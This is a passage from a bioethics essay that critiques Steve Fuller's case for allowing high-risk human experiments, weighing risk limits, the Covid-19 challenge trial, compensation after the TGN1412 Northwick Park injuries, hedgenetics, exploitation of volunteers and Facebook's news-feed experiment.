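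If Fuller's volunteers are like soldiers, society can admit them by changing only the risk ceiling, not its view of suicide. Calling the experiment a route to suicide would also attract the wrong people. Some would have a treatable depression, which casts doubt on their consent, and someone who wants to die has a reason to hide the warning symptoms that researchers most need to hear about. The distinction between accepting death and seeking it becomes less clear when death is almost certain, because volunteers then have little hope of surviving.

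Fuller could reply that a rational person may choose to die and might as well make that death useful. In the 2020 interview he defended rational suicide and said that people with indefinitely long lives may have "a kind of moral responsibility to get off the stage" and make room for others. He also insisted that death should at least be voluntary. These ideas are hard to combine, because if older people are under moral pressure to die, and a deadly experiment is the honourable way to do it, their willingness to enrol is poor evidence of a free choice.

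### Should there be a ceiling?

*Human Sacrifice and Human Experimentation* (1997) describes a conflict in all research on people between respect for the individual's inviolability and the pursuit of knowledge for the benefit of mankind. When someone volunteers willingly, the disagreement is about what inviolability protects. If it protects a person's choices, then limiting the risk they may accept violates it, but if it also protects life and health, their consent may not be enough to justify the risk.

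The lawyer George Annas would keep the Nuremberg Code's limit on risk but remove its tentative exception for researchers who also serve as subjects. Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, finds the exception unpersuasive and says the judges should have ended the sentence before it. A researcher's participation shows sincerity but doesn't make the experiment safer for the other participants.

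Hans Jonas thought scientists should be recruited for experiments first, and the poor, the sick and the captive last. According to Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, he took up the ethics of human experiments in 1967, after some twenty years of "laissez-faire" research on human subjects in America. Jonas feared that an experiment turns a person into a thing, because it uses the body without needing the person's abilities as an agent. His remedy was an unusually demanding form of consent, in which the subject understands the purpose of the research and shares it. His essay on the subject stayed influential. The President's Council on Bioethics in the United States read it as an introduction to its work on regulation and enhancement, according to the transcript of the council's *Sixth Meeting* (2002).

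A well-informed transhumanist would rank high on Jonas's list of suitable subjects, which helps Fuller more than one might expect. But Jonas thought society could live with slower medical progress, so he could accept the willing transhumanist as a subject and still think a better memory was not worth the person's life.

Other writers have debated whether to set a numerical limit on risk. David Resnik (2012), in *Limits on risks for healthy volunteers in biomedical research*, proposed that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. His reasons include that disasters damage science and that volunteers often don't fully understand the risks. His limit still allows considerable risk, since if 100 volunteers each faced a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, the chance of serious harm to at least one would be about 63 per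 cent. Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe (2009), in *Limits to research risks*, rejected any limit fixed in advance, but added that a study's social benefits are usually uncertain, so researchers should be cautious about exposing people to a substantial likelihood of serious harm.

Miller and Joffe have the stronger argument in principle. If an experiment could stop a plague, it would be strange to forbid it because the risk was 2 per cent instead of 1. Resnik's strongest point is about volunteers' understanding, and it applies less to those who are exceptionally well informed. Still, a committee can't easily tell in advance which experiment will stop the plague, and every investigator has an incentive to say that theirs will.

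In *For the Common Good* (2022), the philosopher Alex John London justifies oversight without relying on the need to protect adults from their own choices. He rejects the view that taking personal risks for research is irrational. He treats research as a cooperative undertaking among free and equal people that produces knowledge as a public good. Volunteers usually can't inspect the quality of a study before joining it. Review gives them some assurance, checks the researcher's self-serving estimates, and protects the public trust that other studies depend on.

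This is a more serious problem for Fuller than paternalism. Volunteers can waive protection of their own lives, but not other people's interest in trustworthy research. If a reckless trial kills its subjects and frightens thousands of people away from ordinary trials, the subjects' consent doesn't undo that harm. Only evidence can show how often this would happen, and a well-run trial with fully informed volunteers might do little damage to trust.

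London also asks for social consistency, meaning that the risks people take purely for research should not exceed those that society allows in comparable activities. This makes the military analogy more useful, because a country that lets people volunteer as soldiers or firefighters should explain why it won't let them take a similar risk for equally valuable research. The argument could support much of Fuller's case, but not experiments that most subjects would probably not survive, since fire services don't knowingly send crews out with those odds.

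### Infecting volunteers with Covid-19

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Infection is certain or likely, and the volunteers get little or no medical benefit. During the pandemic, more than 30,000 people registered with the campaign group 1Day Sooner as willing to join such trials. This is some evidence for Harris's view that people are more public-spirited than research rules imply, although registering online is much easier than turning up for a trial.

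The first Covid-19 challenge trial began in London in March 2021. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, Killingley and colleagues (2022) reported on 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29, none of whom had been vaccinated or knowingly infected. The team screened out people with known risk factors, put a very small dose of an early strain into each volunteer's nose, and kept the volunteers in hospital quarantine for at least two weeks. Two volunteers had developed antibodies before the dose, so the main analysis covered 34, of whom 18 caught the virus. Sixteen had mild or moderate symptoms, 15 lost some of their sense of smell or found it distorted, and none had a serious adverse event. The amount of virus peaked about five days after the dose.

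An ethics committee approved all this when doctors had no reliable cure and knew little about long-term effects. The trial is a clear counterexample to Fuller's complaint to IAI that only people close to death can join risky experiments, but it does not test his more extreme proposal. If about 1 in 10,000 infected people in their twenties died, a plausible figure for early 2021, the chance that any of the 36 infected volunteers would die was roughly 1 in 280. That risk of death is well within Resnik's limit. The case for urgency was also weaker because Britain had started vaccinating the public three months earlier.

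The lasting effects are harder to judge. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender et al., 2024) reports that the infected volunteers performed slightly worse on cognitive tests than the uninfected ones for at least a year, although none of them reported cognitive symptoms. The groups had only 18 and 16 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance. If the effect is real, the volunteers agreed to a harm that nobody could have measured in advance and that they did not notice.

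## Who bears the risk, who pays for harm and who benefits

No volunteer in the London Covid-19 trial was injured seriously enough to need a large payment. Some of the experiments Fuller wants to allow would leave people disabled or dead, and he proposes to compensate and honour them.

### Compensation instead of protection

In his 2014 essay on the welfare state, Fuller blames the system's caution on the philosopher John Rawls. On Fuller's reading, Rawls assumed that people who didn't know their place in society would want to avoid faring too badly, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller thinks this lets fear govern how people treat uncertainty. His "proactionary welfare state" would teach citizens to see humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but takes only bearable losses and learns from each one. People would take risks comparable to their ancestors',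 with better monitoring and "adequate compensation, if not restitution, for those violated in the process".

Fuller would prefer this compensation to be money. He would also want the state to honour risk-takers in ways that keep their spirit alive, and people to place less of a life's value in the body. He told the Breakthrough Institute that proactionaries could improve on the past by being clearer about what counts as adequate compensation, rather than by minimising risk.

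The gambler is a poor model for an individual volunteer, who can't recover from dying in an experiment as humanity can. Fuller also ends the essay by saying that proactionaries would like people to get recognition for having done what they could, rather than protection from "the worst consequences of their actions". This is hard to combine with adequate compensation, because lifelong care for a paralysed volunteer is protection from the worst consequences. Perhaps Fuller means that the state should stop preventing risks and pay for the results instead, but that would require a larger safety net than the present one.

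### Six men at Northwick Park

In his 2017 essay for the IEET, Fuller proposes limited liability for the institution that runs a dangerous experiment. He admits that this leaves open who is liable when a subject survives with severe injuries. A drug trial in London in March 2006 severely injured six subjects, all of whom survived.

TeGenero, a small German company, was developing the drug, an antibody called TGN1412, for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Parexel, an American contractor, ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital. Matthews and Baker (2016), in *Ten years after the 'Elephant Man' drug trial*, describe how staff infused the drug into six healthy men in quick succession. Within an hour the first had severe headaches, vomiting and fever. By the next day all six were in intensive care with an extreme immune reaction and failing organs. They all survived, but one, Ryan Wilson, lost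 all his toes and the tips of several fingers.

Compensation came slowly:

- In April 2006 the men's lawyers said they had received an offer of £5,000 each as an interim payment. According to Dyer (2006), in *Payment offered to injured trial participants has strings attached*, the men would have had to accept the company's own scheme, with an arbitrator setting the final amount.
- The men refused. In May, TeGenero paid four of them £10,000 each without conditions, as PharmaTimes' *London drug trial victims get compensation* reported.
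- TeGenero then filed for insolvency before anyone had considered the full claims, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Not Surprised says lawyer for the Northwick Park Trial victims*.
- A year after the trial, Parexel still denied liability, though its insurers had begun talks with the men's lawyers, according to PharmaTimes' *Window is open for compensation in TGN1412 case* (2007).
- In 2008 Medindia's *Victim of Arthritis Drug Trial Horror in UK* reported that Parexel was expected to offer Wilson just over £2 million and the others several hundred thousand pounds each. It had not admitted liability.

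Matthews, who represented several of the men, says the claims succeeded but that the settlement included nothing for illnesses that might develop later. Doctors had warned some of the men that they might face a higher risk of cancer and autoimmune disease.

TeGenero had insured the whole trial for £2 million, or about £333,000 per man. The offer reportedly made to Wilson would alone have used up that sum. In effect, the men had dealt with an institution of limited liability, and they did better than its insurance allowed only because a larger company was also involved. Fuller's proposal would make limited liability the normal arrangement unless the state paid for harm above the limit.

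British industry guidelines from 2012 raised the expected insurance cover to £5 million and gave volunteers up to three years to notify insurers of a possible claim. Matthews and Baker think £5 million could not cover even one catastrophically injured volunteer, though they act for claimants and so have an interest in saying this. The time limit is a problem even if they are wrong about the amount, because some injuries may appear after it has passed. Christopher Gyngell warned that serious side effects of klotho therapy might take five years to appear.

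Illnesses that appear years later are also hard to trace to a trial. 1 Crown Office Row's *John Whitting KC and Emma-Louise Fenelon in landmark drug trial settlement* (2025) describes a patient's claim that depended on separating the drug's effects from those of the underlying disease. A volunteer who develops cancer ten years after an enhancement trial would have to show that they wouldn't have developed it anyway, which is much harder than linking a healthy man's collapse to an infusion he had an hour earlier.

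### Who should pay?

International guidelines already give an answer to Fuller's open question. *A python's embrace* (Winters, 2026) traces the idea of no-fault compensation, which pays injured subjects without making them prove negligence, to legal and medical writers of the early 1970s. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences call for free treatment and, where appropriate, compensation for lost wages, regardless of fault. European Union law requires every member state to have a compensation system for trial injuries.

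*Disparate compensation policies for research related injury* bases the moral case for compensation on beneficence, justice and reciprocity. It argues that participants carry a disproportionate share of the burdens of research, so society owes them something when they get hurt. Fuller could accept all of this, because it fits his picture of the volunteer as someone who takes a risk on everyone's behalf.

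Winters also provides better evidence for Fuller's complaint about insurance than Fuller's own essay does. The University of Oxford sponsored a trial of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, old drugs with a strong safety record, as protection against Covid-19. Extra insurance for the trial cost more than £110,000, or only about £24 for each of the 4,652 participants. It also delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries, which was probably worse, because only two countries had started recruiting by the time vaccines arrived.

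A national compensation fund fits Fuller's welfare state best of the schemes Winters lists. The government would pay injured subjects regardless of who was at fault, and universities would not have to buy a separate insurance policy for each experiment. But Winters notes that researchers may then have less reason to prevent injuries.

The TGN1412 trial shows how much this could matter. According to PharmaTimes, the men's lawyers pointed out that staff had dosed them a few minutes apart, although expert advice was to wait at least a few hours. Since the first symptoms appeared within an hour, waiting would probably have spared most of the men, and the researchers would have learned just as much. A fund could reduce the problem by paying injured volunteers promptly and then recovering the money from careless sponsors, without giving institutions the limited liability Fuller wants for them.

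### Hedgenetics

Fuller and Lipinska also have a plan for sharing the gains from research. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, a favourable review of their book, quotes the main steps of their argument for hedgenetics:

1. Giving genes legal recognition and legal worth acknowledges that they need protection.
2. A patent gives its "inventor" exclusive use, and so can deprive the person from whom researchers took the gene.
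3. Banning gene patents would not help, because "no regulation means that no laws can be invoked when abuse occurs".
4. Society should therefore allow the patents, but decide who may own them and under what restrictions.
5. People should have a collective right to own genes, together with a duty of genetic stewardship.

Suppose 10,000 people carry a variant that protects them from heart disease, and a company wants to develop a drug from it. Under hedgenetics, the company would have to negotiate with the carriers, who could demand a share of the revenue. The name comes from hedge funds, and Scalambrino explains that the arrangement would help the holders guard against changes in the value of their genetic information.

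The third step is the weakest, because a country without gene patents can still protect people through rules on consent, privacy and discrimination. In 2013, the year before the book appeared, the United States Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, in a case about two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Hedgenetics would require the United States to reverse that rule, and companies might then get the patents before the carriers got their rights, a worry Scalambrino also raises.

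The idea of a collective interest has more support. In *Genetic Property Governance*, Simana (2023) argues that American law wrongly lets only one party claim ownership of an individual's genome and neglects its familial and collective aspects. Siblings share much of their DNA, so a person who sells access to their own genome also reveals something about their siblings. But Simana wants the law to recognise several owners at once, which need not mean giving control to a group.

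David and Meredith find it paradoxical that the scheme calls genes intellectual property when they are held collectively and pass directly into the public domain to keep companies from enclosing them. One possible answer comes from software, where programmers use copyright to require that anyone who adapts their code keep it open. A group could likewise own a gene and license it on condition that the results stay public. It could also charge for the gene, but the gene would then not be in the public domain, so Fuller and Lipinska would have to choose which they want.

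Group ownership is also unwieldy for the traits that interest transhumanists most. In the review on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle cites the writer Ramez Naam's point that thousands of genes contribute to IQ and personality. If a memory drug drew on 1,000 variants, each carried by a third of the population, the average person would belong to about 333 groups of owners, and each group would have a tiny claim. Hedgenetics looks more workable for rare conditions caused by a single gene.

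Even under hedgenetics, the duty of stewardship could conflict with a volunteer's freedom. A gene is worth more when researchers have studied its carriers, so the other owners would have a financial reason to press a reluctant carrier to enrol. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the bearer of a genome would be "held responsible" for it, which is a heavy burden because nobody chooses their genome. Hedgenetics would also have done little for the men at Northwick Park, whose injuries had nothing to do with owning a valuable gene.

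### Who takes the risks?

The bioethicist Carl Elliott reviewed *The Proactionary Imperative* for *New Scientist*. In the excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project, he complains that the book shows little awareness of how its plans might sound to vulnerable populations, disabled people or ethnic minorities. Current research regulation is a response to abuses of these groups, and Elliott cites the Tuskegee study and the Nuremberg Code. In a passage that Scalambrino quotes, Elliott says the main question is "who exactly is expected to take those risks, and under what circumstances".

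Fuller could partly answer Elliott's question. The men in the Tuskegee study did not consent to what researchers did to them, so a strict consent rule would have stopped the study without any risk ceiling. But the second half of the question is about the circumstances in which people consent. Rob Oldfield, one of the six men at Northwick Park, told Matthews and Baker that he joined partly for the money and partly to do some good. He remembered that the men had little time to read a ten-page information document, and he did not know that the drug altered the immune system.

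Oldfield had thought of himself as "an ambassador for science", which is close to the spirit Fuller wants to encourage. Afterwards he felt he had been "just equipment within a system, not a human being". This is what Hans Jonas feared would happen to research subjects. Later compensation didn't remove the feeling, although Oldfield said the money helped him rebuild his life.

The fee was £2,000. The Register (2006) reported that Parexel's programmes drew in "cash-strapped students with offers of easy money". It is unclear how typical such motives are, since *Clinical trials and healthy volunteers* (2008) found little data on why healthy people volunteer. Fuller concedes in the IEET essay that his proposal may worsen the exploitation of economically vulnerable subjects, but he doesn't say there what he would do about it.

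Paying more for more dangerous trials would attract the people who most need money, but paying nothing would exclude those who can't give up the time without pay. Compensation for injury is less troubling than a large fee, because hardly anyone would enrol to get it. The best protection against exploitation is probably an income secure enough that people can refuse to take part. A welfare state could provide it, so Fuller would have to keep that part of the old safety net.

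David and Meredith add that people have very unequal information. In Fuller and Lipinska's system, everyone could steer research by investing "economic and biological capital", regardless of how much they know about the science. Someone with savings can invest money and lose only that, while someone without savings has only a body to invest and is less likely to have a scientist in the family to ask about the animal data.

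The benefits may go to other people as well. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the opening of the book compares the psychology of progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting more people. In a pyramid scheme the early recruits profit at the expense of the later ones, but in dangerous research the first subjects tend to suffer most of the injuries, while later customers, perhaps much richer ones, get a treatment that works.

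### Sacrificing oneself and being sacrificed

Fuller's essays mostly describe volunteers, but in the passages Elliott quotes from the book, the authors describe "a revolutionary regime that would permit many harms along the way" and write that many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science". They also call for the courage "to adopt the role of Natural Selector".

The sentence about people who turn out to have been sacrificed could simply be an honest forecast, since any long programme of dangerous research will include volunteers who die in trials that teach nobody anything. The remark about the Natural Selector is harder to read as a forecast, because a selector makes choices about other people. Fuller also promises to compensate "those violated in the process", which is an odd description of volunteers. A researcher who tells a competent adult the truth about a danger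 and obtains free consent has not violated that person if the harm occurs.

In *Social Epistemology Transformed*, William Lynch (2016) thinks the problem lies in Fuller's theology, particularly his use of theodicy, the attempt to reconcile a perfect God with the existence of suffering. Fuller wrote in a 2015 book on knowledge that total knowledge "will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it". Lynch objects that this reasoning "can excuse any level of suffering". He expects human enhancement to favour a select few while failed technologies damage the health of many others, and he compares Fuller to a Leninist who breaks eggs today for an omelette in the future.

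Fuller (2016) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*. He acknowledges that a God who tolerates suffering for the sake of some ultimate good may seem rational and efficient but not very compassionate. He draws on a Protestant view that compassion is only a means to an end. On this view, compassion should help sufferers understand that their plight serves a higher purpose, and it does harm if it makes people feel safe when they are not. Fuller also adopts Jean-Paul Sartre's broad idea of responsibility, that people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do.

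This reply makes planners answerable for their decisions, but it doesn't specify how much suffering would be too much, which was Lynch's complaint. Lynch's objection is less convincing when theodicy is used to interpret past harm. Doctors can learn from Tuskegee without believing that the lessons justified the study. Theodicy becomes dangerous when planners use lessons they hope to learn to justify imposing harm now.

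Fuller gives Jesus as an example of sacrifice, writing that he recognised and accepted his fate and that Christians should try to do the same. But acceptance can justify what researchers do only if it comes before the harm, while the person can still refuse. Someone whom researchers injured without asking may later find a purpose in the injury, but that person still did not volunteer. A democratic vote for mass experimentation would not solve this problem, because it would bind the people who voted against it. Fuller himself lists the domination of minorities among the "scarier features of democratic elections".

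A volunteer can judge before enrolling whether the promised compensation is good enough, but someone whom planners enrol without asking has to take whatever the planners consider adequate, even if no amount would have persuaded that person to join.

### Facebook's experiment on 700,000 users

Facebook's manipulation of its users' news feeds, which became a scandal in 2014, raises the question of whether a share in the results can replace consent. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that a lingering sense that science is alien and untrustworthy was to blame, because it leads companies to hide their intentions. He also endorsed a view he attributes to Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, that the main concern about mass surveillance is whether people can use the information for their own purposes.

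Fuller may be right that most users would have welcomed the study if Facebook had promised them the findings, but predicting that people would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. Even if 90 per cent had welcomed the study, 70,000 users would still have been in it against their wishes. Some of them might have had good reasons to refuse, such as a history of depression.

The findings would also have been of little use to most of them. A particular user couldn't tell from an average effect across hundreds of thousands of people whether a bad week had anything to do with the experiment. Even users who knew which version of the feed they had seen could only guess.

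The American Common Rule lets a committee waive consent when the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver would not harm subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also give subjects relevant information afterwards. Fuller's condition resembles this last requirement, but under the rule, meeting it does not excuse researchers from the others. A committee might have waived consent for a small change to a news feed, but it could not have done so for a gene therapy with unknown risks, however much data the researchers shared.

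Facebook could also have told people that some of them might see an altered feed sometime in the coming year, and let them decline. This would have kept the timing secret but made the sample somewhat less representative.
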